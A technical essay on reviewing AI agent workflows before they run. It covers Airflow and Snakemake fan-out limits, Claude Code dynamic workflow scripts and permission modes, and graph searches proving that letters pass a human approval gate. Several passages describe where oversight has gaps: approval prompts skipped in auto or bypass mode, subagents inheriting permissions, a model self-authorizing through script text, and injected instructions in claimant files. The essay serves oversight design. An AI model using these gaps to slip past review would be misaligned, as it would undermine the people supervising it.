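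When a task returns a list that a mapped task will use, version 2 of Apache Airflow compares the length of that one list with the limit and raises an error if it is too long. A different function calculates the number of copies by multiplying the lengths of the lists together, and it doesn't compare the result with any limit (Apache Airflow, *Source code for airflow.models.expandinput*, version 2.5.1). Two lists of 1,000 items would each pass the check, although their cross product has a million combinations.

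By the same reasoning, the check has some smaller gaps. If a developer joins two lists end to end, the check applies to each list separately rather than to the combined list. It doesn't apply to a list written out in the DAG file, because that list has no source task. The function also returns early when the source task is itself mapped, so a second map over the results of a huge cross product would not be checked.

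Airflow 3 may behave differently, because *Add dynamic task mapping into TaskSDK runtime* (ashb, 2025) moved the creation of copies to the scheduler and divided the code into new classes. A team can check its own version by setting `max_map_length` to 5 and mapping a task over two lists of three items, each from an upstream task. If nine copies appear, the limit applies to each list.

A team can limit the product by having one task build all the combinations and return them as a list of dictionaries for `expand_kwargs`. Airflow then checks the length of that list against the limit and, if it is too long, fails the source task before creating any copies.

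### When the number of copies becomes known

Airflow's tools cover two of the three cases in the catalogue by van der Aalst and colleagues. A loop over a fixed list in the DAG file sets the number of copies of a task at design time, as with the three authorizations for hazardous material. Dynamic task mapping sets it during the run but before any copy starts, as with the flights in a trip. The catalogue also includes copies that nothing waits for, and Airflow allows these because a mapped task doesn't need a later task to collect its results.

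A single mapped task can't handle the eyewitness reports, because Airflow expands it only once. If the third witness mentions a fourth, the scheduler can't add a copy of the task for the fourth to the group already running. A developer has to handle the fourth witness in a later mapped task, in another run, or in a loop inside one task. A later mapped task only postpones the problem, because the fourth witness may mention a fifth.

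This limitation helps a reviewer, because a task placed between the listing and the map can check the final number and then stop the run or ask a person about it. When witnesses lead to more witnesses, a cap can still stop the process, but nobody can approve the final number in advance.

Snakemake, a workflow tool popular in bioinformatics, has a different way of handling lists that are unknown until the run. Its users write rules, each describing how to make one kind of file from other files. When a user asks for a final file, Snakemake works backwards through the rules to find the jobs it needs, which requires the names of the intermediate files. If those names can't be determined in advance, for instance because a job unpacks an archive with unknown contents, the workflow's author declares that job's rule a *checkpoint*. Snakemake runs the checkpoint, then works out the rest of the graph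 again using the files that now exist.

In the claim letter, the checkpoint would unpack the claimant's archive, and the drafting rule would require one summary per unpacked file, so 40 files would add 40 summary jobs. This is much like mapping, except that the recalculation can add jobs of several kinds. For example, a scanned page may need a text-recognition job before its summary, while a typed document does not. Snakemake adds that job automatically if a rule for it exists.

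A reviewer can still read every rule beforehand, because a checkpoint adds only jobs, but can't see how the rules will combine. Snakemake's dry run, which lists the planned jobs without running them, can't list jobs that depend on the checkpoint's output. An Airflow group with a branch for scanned pages takes more work to write, but one diagram shows all its alternatives before the run starts.

### Loops from one run to the next

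Airflow checks for cycles within a DAG, but one DAG can start another. The usual means is `TriggerDagRunOperator`, a ready-made task that starts a new run of whichever DAG its argument names. That can be the DAG that contains the task:

```python
TriggerDagRunOperator(task_id="again", trigger_dag_id="claim_letter")
```

If this is the last task in the `claim_letter` DAG, each run starts the next one. Each run is still an acyclic graph, but together the runs form an endless loop. A branch before the last task lets the loop end. An Airflow user could use this pattern to send a failed draft back for another attempt, or to follow up a newly discovered witness.

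In the drawing of the DAG, the task that starts the next run looks like any other final task. The name of the DAG to start is in the code, and it may be the output of an earlier task. Airflow's limit on simultaneous runs of a DAG doesn't stop the loop, because each run can finish soon after it starts the next. The DAG's author has to add a cap, for example by passing a counter to each new run and stopping after the fifth. The task that starts the next run can also be a mapped task, so one run may start several. If each run starts two more, the number of new runs doubles with each round.

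In Airflow, an *asset* is a named piece of data, and an update to it can start runs of other DAGs. Since version 3.3.0, one update can start runs for many time periods, such as each day in a month. Apache Airflow's *release notes* describe a setting that limits the total fan-out from each update. Ideally, `max_map_length` would limit the total as well.

Other schedulers have explicit loops. Kestra, another open-source scheduler, has a task that repeats its child tasks and tests a condition after each round. According to Kestra's *LoopUntil*, the loop stops when the condition is true or when it reaches a maximum number of rounds or a maximum duration, and the workflow's author can choose whether reaching a maximum counts as a failure. Because the exit condition and the limits are defined with the loop, it is much easier to review than a DAG that starts itself.

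Airflow may get something similar. Daniel Standish, in a comment on the proposal AIP-104, describes another proposal, AIP-111, as being about running a task or group of tasks repeatedly until a condition holds.

### Moving the repetition inside one task

Mapping over a long list uses a lot of resources. The scheduler has to create a task instance for every item, track it and record its state in a database, and each instance takes up a slot on a worker. In AIP-104, Blain (2026) proposes repeating the work inside a single task instead. A developer would write `iterate` in place of `expand`, and one task instance on one worker would process the whole list, either one item at a time or several at once.

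Blain's example downloads data about 100 Pokémon. With `expand` this takes 100 task instances, and with `iterate` it takes one. A third option, `batch`, divides the list into parts and gives each part its own task instance.

The proposal is inconsistent about how `batch` divides the list. Blain says the scheduler's load falls in proportion to the batch size, which implies that `size=2` would turn 100 items into 50 tasks of two items each. But a comparison at the end of the proposal lists two tasks with about 50 items each. The two readings differ by a factor of 25 in the number of tasks, which is a good reason to test the setting before using it.

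With `iterate`, the scheduler would handle one task instead of 100. Mapping gives each item its own log and state in Airflow's interface, and if one item fails, only that item runs again. With `iterate`, the interface would show a single combined result. The task would still retry items individually, but if the worker died, the task could lose its record of the batch in progress and repeat items that had already succeeded. This is harmless for downloads, but if the task sends letters, some claimants could get theirs twice.

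The loss would matter most for a task like the mapped shell command. An investigator can open each command's instance after a mapped run to see whether that command succeeded, but an iterated run would leave only one instance for the whole list and whatever the task's code had logged.

Standish doubts that the feature is necessary, because a task can already loop over its input. That is a fair objection. It also means that one box in an Airflow drawing can represent many pieces of work, so a reviewer who wants to know how many letters a DAG can send already has to read the sending task's code. If Airflow adopts `iterate`, the repetition will at least appear in the line of code that connects the tasks, where it is easier to find than a loop in the middle of a function.

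In August 2026, the proposal's page still listed it as a draft planned for release 3.4.0, and linked to a vote without giving the result. Apache Airflow's current *Release Notes* are for version 3.4.0, so the draft label may be out of date. To tell if an installed version includes the proposed feature, the reliable test is whether its tasks have an `iterate` method.

Blain is thinking of lists of thousands to millions of items but doesn't mention `max_map_length`. At that setting's default value, Airflow would reject most of these lists. If Airflow exempts iterated tasks from the limit, a developer who replaces `expand` with `iterate` to reduce the scheduler's load will also remove the cap on list length, and would need to add a new cap in the task that produces the list.

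## Workflow scripts that a model writes for one run

Developers usually write a LangGraph or Airflow graph once and use it for many runs, so a slow, careful review can be worth the time. In some newer systems, a language model writes the orchestration for each job shortly before the job starts, which Yue and colleagues call generation.

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has supported workflow scripts that the Claude model writes for a single run since late May 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* describes scripts that run tens to hundreds of *subagents*. A subagent is a separate run of a model with its own instructions, conversation and tools. The script is ordinary JavaScript, and a separate runtime executes it in the background while the user continues the session.

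*A harness for every task* (Anthropic, 2026) explains why to move the plan into code. When Claude works in one long conversation, it may declare a security review finished after 35 of its 50 items, or lose track of the original instructions as the system condenses older messages. *LLM-as-Code* (Qi, Zhang et al., 2026) argues more generally that programs should control loops and branches. A model that runs its own loop to fetch and summarize eight web pages may fetch one page twice, miss another or stop early, whereas a `for` loop visits each page once.

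That guarantee covers how the loop runs. In a dynamic workflow, a model also writes the loop, and if it chooses the wrong folder, the runtime will process every file in that folder.

### The claim letter as a script

Claude might write the claim letter roughly like this, using the functions in Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows*, the feature's manual page:

```javascript
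export const meta = {
  name: 'claim-letter',
  description: 'Read the files in a claim and draft a letter',
  phases: [{ title: 'Read the files' }, { title: 'Draft and check' }],
}

const LIST = { type: 'object', required: ['files'], properties: {
  files: { type: 'array', items: { type: 'string' } } } }
const VERDICT = { type: 'object', required: ['pass', 'problems'], properties: {
  pass: { type: 'boolean' }, problems: { type: 'string' } } }

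phase('Read the files')
const found = await agent(`List the files in claim ${args.claim}.`,
                          { schema: LIST })
const readings = await pipeline(found.files, file =>
  agent(`Summarise ${file}.`, { label: file }))
const notes = readings.filter(Boolean).join('\n')

phase('Draft and check')
let letter
let check = { pass: false, problems: 'none yet' }
while (!check.pass) {
  letter = await agent(
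    `Write to the claimant.\nNotes: ${notes}\nFix: ${check.problems}`)
  check = await agent(`Check this letter.\n${letter}`, { schema: VERDICT })
}
return letter
```

Each call to `agent()` starts one subagent. The optional schema lists the fields the subagent must return, so the script can test them. `pipeline()` runs the reading agent once per file, which is the fan-out. A third function, `parallel()`, starts several agent tasks together, and the script continues only once every one has finished. The script can't open files or run commands itself, so the agents do both.

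With *n* files and *r* rounds, the script starts *n* + 2*r* + 1 agents, or eight for three files and one failed check. The `while` loop has no iteration limit and ends only when the checking agent returns `pass: true`. If that never happens, something outside the script has to stop it.

The call to `filter(Boolean)`, which also appears in Anthropic's own sample script, can hide a failure. If an agent in a pipeline fails, the run continues with `null` in place of its result, and `filter(Boolean)` drops the nulls. For a claim with 40 files, one failed reading would produce a letter based on 39 notes, with no error. An insurer would probably prefer a line that stops the run when a reading fails.

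The script ends before approval and sending because a dynamic workflow can't ask the user a question partway through. A run pauses on its own only when an agent needs permission for an action or when the user reaches a usage limit. Anthropic advises running each stage as its own workflow when a person has to sign off between stages. Here the first workflow returns the letter, a person reads it, and a separate step sends it. No branch in the script can then skip the human review, though an agent with access to e-mail could still send the letter without it.

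### When Claude Code asks for approval

In the terminal, the approval prompt shows the workflow's planned phases. The user can start the run, cancel it or choose "View raw script" to read the code, and a keyboard shortcut opens the script in an editor. When running a bundled, saved or plugin workflow by name, the user can also choose to start it and not be asked again in that project. Claude Code doesn't offer this option for a script that Claude has written for the current task.

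Whether the prompt appears depends on the session's *permission mode*, which sets the actions Claude can take without asking, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*.

| Session | Who reviews Claude's actions | When the workflow prompt appears |
|---|---|---|
| Manual mode | The user, for most edits, commands and network access | Every run, unless the user has chosen not to be asked again about that workflow |
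| Accept-edits mode | The user, except for file edits and common file commands in the working folder | As in manual mode |
| Auto mode | A second model, called the classifier | The first launch only |
| Bypass mode | Nobody, for most actions | Never |
| Non-interactive runs | Depends on the mode and rules | Never |

Anthropic recommends auto mode for dynamic workflows. In this mode, the user consents once, Claude Code records the consent in their settings, and later workflows start without a prompt. Asking only once is hard to justify because Claude writes a different script for each task. A user could approve a script that looks for unused code and, a month later, without seeing the phases or code of the new script, have one run that rewrites the payment system.

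The *ultracode* setting lets Claude plan a workflow for every substantive task in the session. Combined with auto mode, it removes even the first prompt.

Non-interactive runs, such as those started by another program, never show the prompt, but the launch must still be allowed by a permission rule, the classifier, bypass mode, a *hook* (a small program that Claude Code runs at set points) or a callback in the host application. The callback is the most useful of these for review. According to Anthropic's tool reference, a launch must supply the script, its name or its path, so a host application could show the code to a person before allowing it.

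A rule such as `Workflow(claim-letter)` approves a saved workflow by name, so it allows whichever script has that name. If the project and the user's home folder each have a script with the same name, the project's script takes precedence. A team that approves workflows by name should therefore control who can change the script files.

### The phase list, the script, or neither

For the claim letter, the prompt would show titles such as "Read the files" and "Draft and check". These titles would be just as accurate if the loop had a maximum of three rounds or if the second phase contained an agent that e-mailed the claimant.

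The model writes the titles as part of the script, and their documented function is to group agents in the progress view. The list can be incomplete, because if the script calls `phase()` with a title that isn't in it, the run shows an extra group. Similarly, the return annotation on a LangGraph `Command` affects the drawing but is not known to restrict the run.

| What the person sees | What they learn about the claim letter | What they still don't know |
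|---|---|---|
| Phase list | Two stages and their intended order | The loop, the fan-out, the agents' instructions and the handling of failures |
| Script | Every place that starts an agent, the exit condition, the missing maximum and the dropped nulls | The number of files and rounds, the agents' answers and what they do with their tools |
| Neither | Only the limits and permissions already in force | Everything about this particular job |

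The script is in one respect easier to review than a LangGraph program. An agent in a workflow returns text or data, and only the script's own code uses that to choose a branch, so a reader can follow every decision in one file without searching the tools for hidden routes.

The instructions are harder to predict from the script. Every node is a general-purpose agent, and its task is a string that the script can build during the run. In the code above, each string has a fixed beginning, such as "Summarise". A script could instead ask one agent for a plan and pass each step to another agent as its whole instruction. Someone reading that script would see the call but not what kind of work the agent would do, much as with Airflow's mapped shell command.

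Before a run, Claude Code checks the script and rejects it if it has a syntax error or tries to load a library. These checks establish only that the program can start, so the endless loop in the claim letter would pass them. After a syntax error, the tool still returns the status "async_launched" and puts the problem in a separate error field, so a host application has to check that field too.

Users who skipped the prompt can still read the script later. Claude Code saves every run's script to a file, and the progress view shows each agent's instructions and recent tool calls. Users can use these to investigate a run or to decide whether to stop one that has gone wrong, but by then the agents have started work.

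### Separate checks on the agents' actions

Approving a workflow doesn't exempt its agents' file edits and commands from the session's usual permission checks. Anthropic says that rules denying a tool apply in every mode, including bypass. If an insurer denied the e-mail tool while the drafting workflow ran, no agent could send the letter through that tool, whatever the script contained.

Hooks also apply inside subagents. In one example from Anthropic's manual, a hook inspects each database query before it runs and blocks any that would write data. This allows it to check queries that didn't exist when the user approved the script.

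In auto mode, the classifier makes many of these decisions. Claude Code marks the instructions that a script passes to its agents as computed text, so they don't count as requests from the user. Without this rule, a model could authorize its own actions by writing "the user wants you to send this" into a script.

Subagents generally inherit the main session's permission mode when it is auto, accept-edits or bypass. A user who turns off permission prompts in the main session may therefore also turn them off for a few hundred agents. In June 2026, PromptArmor's *Claude Dynamic Workflows Inaccurate Permissions Docs* (2026) reported that workflow agents inherited the session's mode, although the documentation at the time said they always ran in accept-edits mode.

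Scripts can also separate duties between agents. Anthropic's engineers recommend a "quarantine" in which agents that read untrusted public content can't take high-privilege actions, and other agents take them instead. The claimant's files should be handled with the same caution, since one of them could contain text written to influence the model. A reviewer can look for this separation in the script and the agents' definitions, but not in the phase list.

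### Repeating the same calls after a stop

In a workflow script, the JavaScript calls that read the clock (`Date.now()` and `new Date()` without arguments) or generate random numbers (`Math.random()`) raise an error. A script that needs the date must receive it as an input.

The reason is that when a user relaunches a stopped run, Claude Code starts the script again from the first line, and each call to an agent that had finished returns its saved answer. If the user stops the claim letter during its second draft, then on relaunch the listing, the readings, the first draft and the first check all return immediately, and the second draft starts over. This works only if the script makes the same calls in the same order. A random choice near the top could lead the script to make different calls, which the saved answers would no longer match.

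The ban also makes it easier to reconstruct a run. An investigator who has the script, its inputs and the agents' answers can work out every branch the script took. This supplies much of what Alnasir found missing from ordinary records, because the saved script contains the rule that turned a model's output into a decision. The ban does not make the agents' behaviour any less variable.

Relaunching can repeat finished work. If an agent failed, Claude Code reruns it and every agent that started after it, including those that completed. In Anthropic's example, a script starts A, B, C and D, and B fails. The relaunch reuses A's answer and runs the other three again. If the claim letter script ended with an agent that sent the letter, a user who relaunched it to recover one failed reading would send the claimant a second letter. This is another reason to leave the sending step out of the script.

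After someone edits the script, Claude Code reuses the answers from agents before the first one whose instructions have changed, then runs that agent and everything after it. Before version 2.1.305, some finished agents could run again even when nobody had edited the script, according to Anthropic's newer copy of the manual.

### The runtime's limits

A run can start at most 1,000 agents. By default, up to 16 can work at once, or fewer on a machine with few processors. Since version 2.1.269, a user can set this limit from 1 to 256. One call to `pipeline()` or `parallel()` accepts up to 4,096 items.

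The total limit of 1,000 stops the claim letter's endless loop. With three files, it allows 498 rounds, compared with about five thousand under LangGraph's current default. Unlike LangGraph's limit, it also covers the fan-out, because every reading counts toward the 1,000. If each file needs its own agent, a claim with 2,000 files would fit within the list limit but exceed the total.

Claude Code rejects a list of more than 4,096 items with an error. Anthropic explains that shortening the list instead would silently drop part of the work. Airflow's `zip` silently drops items when its lists differ in length.

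Counting agents is still only a rough way to limit cost. An agent can make many model and tool calls, and one that stalls can restart up to five times, with the model provider charging for the tokens (units of text) used in each attempt. By default, subagents in Claude Code can also start other subagents, up to three layers below the main conversation. If this applies to a workflow's agents, the script doesn't show every agent that could run. Denying them the `Agent` tool would prevent this. They can't start another workflow, because Claude Code withholds the `Workflow` tool from every subagent.

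Some of the other numbers in the manual are only advisory. Under the default size guideline, Claude aims for fewer than ten agents on most plans, but a prompt that calls for more agents overrides the guideline. A warning appears when a run schedules more than 25 agents or its projected use exceeds 1.5 million tokens, but the run continues, and ultracode hides the warning.

Anthropic's engineers also say that a phrase such as "use 10k tokens" in the prompt sets a cap. The manual's table of limits doesn't list this cap, so it's worth testing with a small budget before relying on it. The safest limit for the claim letter is in the script itself, such as a `for` loop of five rounds that returns the last draft with a warning.

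### Languages that leave less to check

*AgentEvolver* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent system, published in October, whose workflow language requires every loop to state a bound, which JavaScript does not. Each workflow is a restricted program in HTML that a person can read before it runs. The compiler accepts a defined set of branches, mappings and loops instead of arbitrary code. Further limits apply to fan-out, nesting, concurrency, the number of agents and elapsed time.

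A claim-letter workflow limited to 100 files and five rounds could start at most 111 agents, not counting retries. The reviewer can work this out from the program's text without guessing how often the checker will find a problem. The nesting limit matters because the bounds of nested loops and mappings multiply. Mapping over 100 files inside a five-round loop can produce 500 readings.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds can't be used to judge whether the work is worth doing. Their experiments test the system as a whole, so the argument for the language depends on its design. That argument is good, because a compiler can easily catch a missing loop bound.

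The system also keeps better track of what a reviewer has seen. It stores an exact copy of each version of a workflow and rejects different content under the same version. A changed program can't silently continue from the old version's saved progress. By contrast, LangGraph lets a paused run continue through a changed graph, and Claude Code reuses the answers that come before the first change.

AgentEvolver also has a freer option, Code Mode, in which an agent writes a one-off Python program that combines several operations. Calls through the system's own tools still pass the usual policy and budget checks, but Zhang and colleagues warn that the separate process the program runs in isn't a security sandbox. A reviewer who relies on the workflow language's bounds has to make sure that the agent can't do the same job in Code Mode.

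The Strands Agents graph tool accepts only acyclic graphs and is stricter still because it also leaves out conditional edges. For the claim letter, the agent would first list the files, then submit a graph with three readings, a draft and a check. An application could show a person those five nodes before running them, and the count would be exact apart from retries.

If the check fails, though, this graph has no way back to drafting, so the agent has to submit another graph, and perhaps another after that. Each graph is a fixed DAG with a known number of tasks, but the number of graphs depends on the model. Because the loop is outside the graph, as it is when an Airflow DAG triggers itself, the application needs to cap how many graphs the agent can submit.

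### Changing the plan during the run

A Claude Code script stays fixed once it starts, and changing it requires relaunching the run from an edited version. The number of agents can vary with the data, but every decision follows a rule set before the first agent starts.

With Claude Code's ordinary subagents, by contrast, Claude starts one, reads its report and then decides what to start next, so no plan fixes the later steps. A reviewer can restrict the tools and permissions in advance and watch the run, but has no complete plan to approve.

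Qi and colleagues' design falls between the two. The program controls each loop and branch, but a model's judgment can trigger a function that makes further model calls, so the call graph grows during the run. A reviewer can read every function and any limit on its loops, but the graph's depth and shape depend on the model's answers.

A plan can also change between scripts, even if each script is fixed. With ultracode on, one request may produce a workflow to understand some code, another to change it and a third to verify the change. Claude can write the second after seeing the results of the first. If the session asks for approval each time, this helps the person, who can use the first script's results to judge the second. In auto mode, the same sequence runs without a pause.

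A user can save a good script in the project's repository, where colleagues can review it as they would other code, test it and track changes. Later runs will then use the same orchestration. Anthropic's engineers also suggest that users who want more flexibility can have Claude treat a shared workflow as a template instead of running it verbatim. Claude may then write a new script based on the one the team reviewed.

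## Which steps and orderings can be proved before the run

The reviewer of the claim letter's graph probably cares most that no letter goes out without approval. A short argument from the template can settle this if the template is complete, but old traces can't, because the next run may take a route that no earlier run took.

Suppose the template declares every node and every edge that a run could use. A run then begins at the entry, and each later step follows an edge from an earlier one, so the run moves along a path in the template. Anything true of every path is therefore true of every run, whatever the model writes and whichever way the branches go:

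runs ⊆ paths, so if every path has property P, every run has it too

*Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) defines a trace of an agent workflow as a sequence of nodes in which an edge leads from each node to the next.

The claim letter's graph has infinitely many paths, because drafting and checking can repeat any number of times. A reviewer can prove without listing them that every path to `send_letter` goes through `check_draft` and then `approve`, because the only arrow into `send_letter` comes from `approve` and the only arrow into `approve` comes from `check_draft`.

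A reviewer can prove from the template's paths that no letter skips the gate, but not that the claimant will ever get a letter. A path to the sending step shows only that the template allows a letter to go out, and the checking model might still fail every draft.

### Paths that no run takes

The template usually has more paths than the runs can take, which makes it an over-approximation. Suppose the insurer's agent can also pay claims. An early branch sends claims above €10,000 to a person for approval, and smaller ones skip that step. A later branch pays claims above €10,000 by bank transfer and smaller ones by voucher. The graph then has a path that skips approval and makes the transfer. No run can take this path, because the amount doesn't change between the two branches, but a search of the paths will still report a large payment without approval.

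Mokhov, Mitchell and Peyton Jones (2020), in *Build Systems à la Carte*, give a similar example from a spreadsheet:

```
B1: IF(C1=1, B2, A2)
B2: IF(C1=1, A1, B1)
```

Suppose the spreadsheet formulas in B1 and B2 each refer to the other cell, so the graph of references has a cycle. If C1 is 1, B1 reads B2 and B2 reads A1. Otherwise, B2 reads B1 and B1 reads A2. The calculation is therefore never circular. The build tool Make couldn't handle this pair because it orders its tasks before it starts, but Excel can because it works out the order as it calculates.

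False alarms take time to check, and a reviewer who sees many of them may start to ignore every alarm. Xavier and colleagues assume that a run could take any conditional edge, and they didn't measure how many false alarms this causes. A graph's designer can often remove a false alarm by redrawing the graph. For example, putting the bank transfer directly after the person's approval, in the same branch, removes the misleading path.

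A checker could also try to read the conditions. It could easily work out that "above €10,000" has the same answer both times, but no checker can do this for every condition. If a checker could always tell whether a routing function ever returns "send", it could also tell whether any given program finishes, because a routing function can be written to run that program and then return "send", which it does only if the program finishes. Alan Turing proved that no checker can tell this for every program. Rice's theorem, from Henry Gordon Rice's dissertation of 1951, extends the result to every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. A checker that always gives an answer must therefore sometimes be wrong, and its designer can only choose whether it errs by flagging safe programs or by missing unsafe ones.

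When a language model makes the decision, it's safest to assume that it could give any answer the branch allows, because nobody can test it on every claim it might read. Turing's argument doesn't apply to a model with a limit on its output, since such a model always finishes.

If the checker ignores the conditions, it can solve the problem with a simple graph search. It starts at one node, follows the edges and marks each node it reaches so that it never expands the same node twice. It therefore looks at each node and edge at most once, and the running time grows in proportion to the size of the graph. The search finishes even if the graph has loops. In the claim letter example, it covers infinitely many paths by searching six nodes.

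### Steps that are fixed, selected or generated

An over-approximation is possible only if the alternatives can be read before the run. Researchers in functional programming have worked out quite precisely when this is possible. They use *effect* to mean anything a program does besides computing a value, such as reading a file or sending a message.

*Selective Applicative Functors* (Mokhov, Lukyanov and colleagues, 2019) starts with a small program that reads a line of text and prints "pong" if the line is "ping". In the most general style, the program is a read followed by a function that takes the line and returns the next action. An analyser can't list the possible actions without the line, which it can get only by running the program. In the style the paper proposes, the program turns the line into a yes or no and states the print action separately. The analyser can then see both the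 read and the print before the run, but not whether the print will happen.

They place this style, which they call *selective*, between two older ones. In an *applicative* program, all the effects are fixed in advance. In a *monadic* program, the result of one effect can determine all the effects after it. The 2020 work on build systems illustrates the three with spreadsheet formulas, and each has a counterpart in task graphs:

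| Structure | Spreadsheet formula | Counterpart in a task graph | What a reader can list before the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicative | `A1 + A2` | Ordinary edges | Exactly the steps that will run |
| Selective | `IF(C1=1, B2, A2)` | A conditional edge with a map of its targets | Every step that might run |
| Monadic | `INDIRECT("A" & C1)` | Tasks or routes that the run generates | Only the steps before the first generated one |

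The last formula puts the letter A in front of whatever C1 contains and reads the cell with that name. If C1 is the result of a long calculation, nobody knows which cell the formula needs until that calculation finishes.

The formal difference is in where one symbol stands. Below, `f b` means a computation that has effects and produces a value of type `b`:

```
select:  f (Either a b)  ->  f (a -> b)  ->  f b
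bind:    f a             ->  (a -> f b)  ->  f b
```

Both operators combine two steps into one. With `select`, the selective operator, the first step produces one of two kinds of value. One kind requires the second step to run, and the other allows the program to skip it. Either way, the second step is a complete computation that an analyser can inspect. With `bind`, the monadic operator, the second argument is a function, so the second computation doesn't exist until the first has produced a value.

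The same selective program can be both executed and analysed. Skipping unneeded effects makes sense during execution, but Hackage's *Control.Selective*, the documentation of a library for such programs, notes that it would defeat the purpose of an analysis. The library's `Over` mode therefore collects the effects on both sides of every choice. Its `Under` mode collects only those that are "guaranteed to occur", as OCaml's *package preface* puts it. For the branch after the claim letter's check, `Over` would list checking, drafting and approval, while `Under` would list only checking. A reviewer can rule out any step missing from the `Over` list and be sure that every step on the `Under` list happens.

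The choice can have more than two outcomes, as long as the program can enumerate them. LangGraph's dictionary of "pass" and "fail" meets this condition. A model that names the next node in free text doesn't, but because LangGraph's list of nodes is fixed, a reader can still treat the route as a choice among all of them, as LangGraph's drawing does. This over-approximation is correct but rules out almost nothing.

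Loops can also be written with selective functors. Hackage's *Selective applicative functors* defines a loop as a condition followed, if the condition holds, by the same loop again. An analyser that wrote out the effects in order would produce an endless list. A task graph keeps the description finite by using an arrow back to an earlier step, but it doesn't show how many times the loop will run.

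Each increase in freedom limits static analysis. Capriotti and Kaposi (2014), in *Free Applicative Functors*, prefer applicative structure when a computation's shape is fixed beforehand, because it permits such analysis. *Program Adverbs and Tlön Embeddings* (2022) treats conditional structure as a compromise that can express more but makes the analysis less accurate.

### Where fan-out belongs

Build systems have had dynamic fan-out for a long time. In an example by Mokhov and colleagues, the build system Shake packs a software release into one archive. A text file lists the files to pack, but it may not exist until the build has produced it. The rule for the archive first declares a dependency on the text file, then reads the names and declares a dependency on each listed file. Make can't express such a rule directly, because it requires all dependencies in advance. Mokhov and colleagues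 call Make's dependencies *static* and Shake's *dynamic*.

The claim letter's readings are dynamic in the same sense, so their fan-out belongs in the monadic row of the table. But a reviewer can prove more than that row suggests. The code fixes the kind of step as `read_file`, and the run determines only how many of these steps there are and what their inputs are, so only reading can happen at that point.

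How a step is classified therefore depends on how specifically it is described. "Draft a letter" always follows the readings and looks applicative, but "Send this exact text to the model" depends on the notes, so earlier results determine it. Most task graphs combine a fixed order with inputs that are unknown before the run. Functional programmers also have a structure for this combination, called an *arrow*, and *Freer Arrows and Why You Need Them in Haskell* (2025) describes three variants that can be analyzed statically. Such an analysis can establish the order of the steps but not their inputs.

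A trace of one run can't establish in advance what another run will depend on. Mokhov and colleagues wrote a function that lists the dependencies of an applicative formula without doing any arithmetic. For a monadic formula, they had to run it on actual values and record what it read. The formula in B1 read C1 and B2 when C1 was 1, and C1 and A2 when C1 was 2. Each record was correct for its own run but omitted a cell that the other run read.

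### Deleting the gate

A reviewer can test whether every path to `send_letter` passes a person by deleting the human gate from the graph and searching for a path from the start to `send_letter`. If the search finds one, that path has no person on it, and the reviewer can inspect it directly. Xavier and colleagues use this test for any set of sensitive tools.

In the claim-letter graph, deleting `approve` leaves only the listing, reading, drafting and checking steps reachable from the start, so the graph passes. If a developer adds a shortcut from `check_draft` to `send_letter` for claims under €100, the search can reach `send_letter` even with `approve` deleted, so the graph fails. A weaker test that only looks for a human approval step somewhere in the graph would pass both versions.

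In graph theory, a node *dominates* another if it lies on every path from the start to that node. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) uses dominance as the basic condition for approvals of irreversible actions. The paper adds that different branches may need different gates. If medical claims require a doctor's approval and other claims a clerk's, deleting all the gates at once shows only that somebody approves each letter. To check that a doctor approves every medical letter, the reviewer would delete only the doctor's gate and search the medical branch.

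A run can also pass through a gate without getting approval. The gate in the claim letter has two exits, and a run still passes through it when the person answers "no". *PolicyGuide* (2026) has a model turn a written policy into a graph for an agent to follow, and it instructs the model that a gate is satisfied only when the permitting condition holds, never merely because the agent has run the check.

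The test can cover this case if the reviewer deletes only the "yes" edge and keeps the gate, `approve`, and its other edges. Suppose someone added a `Command` but left behind an old unconditional edge from `approve` to `send_letter`. The search would find that edge, whereas deleting the whole node would also delete the edge and hide the mistake.

### One approval and many sendings

The test has a more serious weakness when a graph contains cycles. Suppose a new node, `confirm_delivery`, runs after `send_letter`. If the letter bounces, the node looks up another address and goes back to `send_letter`. The graph still passes the test, because deleting the gate leaves no path from the start to `send_letter`. But after the person approves one letter to one address, the agent can keep sending it to new addresses without asking again.

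The repair is to start the search in two places, at the start and at the sending itself:

```python
edges = {
    "START":       ["list_files"],
    "list_files":  ["read_file"],
    "read_file":   ["write_draft"],
    "write_draft": ["check_draft"],
    "check_draft": ["write_draft", "approve"],
    "approve":     ["send_letter", "END"],
    "send_letter": ["END"],
    "END":         [],
}

def reachable(starts, deleted):
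    seen = set()
    todo = [n for s in starts for n in edges[s]]
    while todo:
        node = todo.pop()
        if node not in seen and node not in deleted:
            seen.add(node)
            todo += edges[node]
    return seen

"send_letter" in reachable(["START", "send_letter"], {"approve"})   # False
```

The search begins with the successors of `send_letter`, so it finds the node only if some route leads back to it. If the result is false, every sending on a path has its own approval, so a path never contains more sendings than visits to the gate. This holds because if two consecutive sendings had no gate between them, that stretch of the path would survive the deletion and the search would find `send_letter` again. The same reasoning applies to the stretch before the first sending. In a graph with several nodes that can send, the search should start from all of them and look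 for any of them.

A third kind of starting point is every node that can change the letter or its address. Searching from these nodes would expose changes made after approval. For example, if a translation node stands between `approve` and `send_letter`, the person approves an English letter but the claimant gets a French one that nobody has read. In the original graph, the search would start only at `write_draft`, which can't reach `send_letter` once the gate is removed.

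All of these versions fail under dynamic fan-out. Suppose the approved letter goes to all 40 people involved in an accident, and the gate's exit creates one run of `send_letter` for each recipient. Each run follows a visit to the gate, but all 40 share the same visit.

| Change to the claim letter | Sending reachable from the start without the gate? | Sending reachable from itself without the gate? | What a run can do |
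|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | Send once, after a visit to the gate |
| Shortcut for small claims | Yes | No | Send with no approval |
| Bounced letters go back to sending | No | Yes | Send repeatedly after one approval |
| Bounced letters go back to the gate | No | No | Send repeatedly, with a new visit each time |
| One sending per recipient after the gate | No | No | Send any number of letters after one approval |

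Moving the gate inside the fan-out would give each letter its own approval, but the person would then face 40 requests and might stop reading them carefully. The other solution is for the person to approve a complete list of letters and addresses once, with a check during the run that each letter and its address are on the list and that the letter is sent only once. Nodes and edges can't express that check, because it concerns particular letters.

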